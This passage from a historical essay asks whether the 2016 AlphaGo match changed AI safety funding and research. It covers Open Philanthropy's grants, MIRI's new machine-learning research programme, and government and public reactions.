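It is hard to find a safety team or grant that was created because of a match. Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to spend on AI risk in the spring of 2016. Its notes of the April conversation with Hanson include "recent developments in deep learning" as a reason to think that AGI might need only a few more advances, but they do not mention AlphaGo, although the last game in Seoul was only five weeks old. Open Philanthropy also considered funding the opposite view, and George Mason University drew up a budget for it to support Hanson's study of AI as ordinary software. That August, Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to a new centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, who had been warning about advanced AI since before the match.

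MIRI is the most likely case of AlphaGo changing research plans. During the match, a reader on LessWrong asked whether the institute should rethink its approach, now that neural networks were doing so well. In May 2016 MIRI announced a second research programme, on AI that resembles today's machine learning, and assigned half its researchers to it. The timing is consistent with AlphaGo's influence, and Yudkowsky had called AlphaGo a warning sign in January. But neural networks had been improving quickly for four years, and MIRI could have made the same decision because of the Atari results. A private message from that spring naming AlphaGo as the reason would settle the question, but none has come to light.

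The governments that responded to AlphaGo, South Korea's and China's, wanted more AI. No one has traced a law to Musk's call for regulation on the night of the Dota win, but the call strengthened Eric Horvitz's suspicion that OpenAI was playing games to frighten people.
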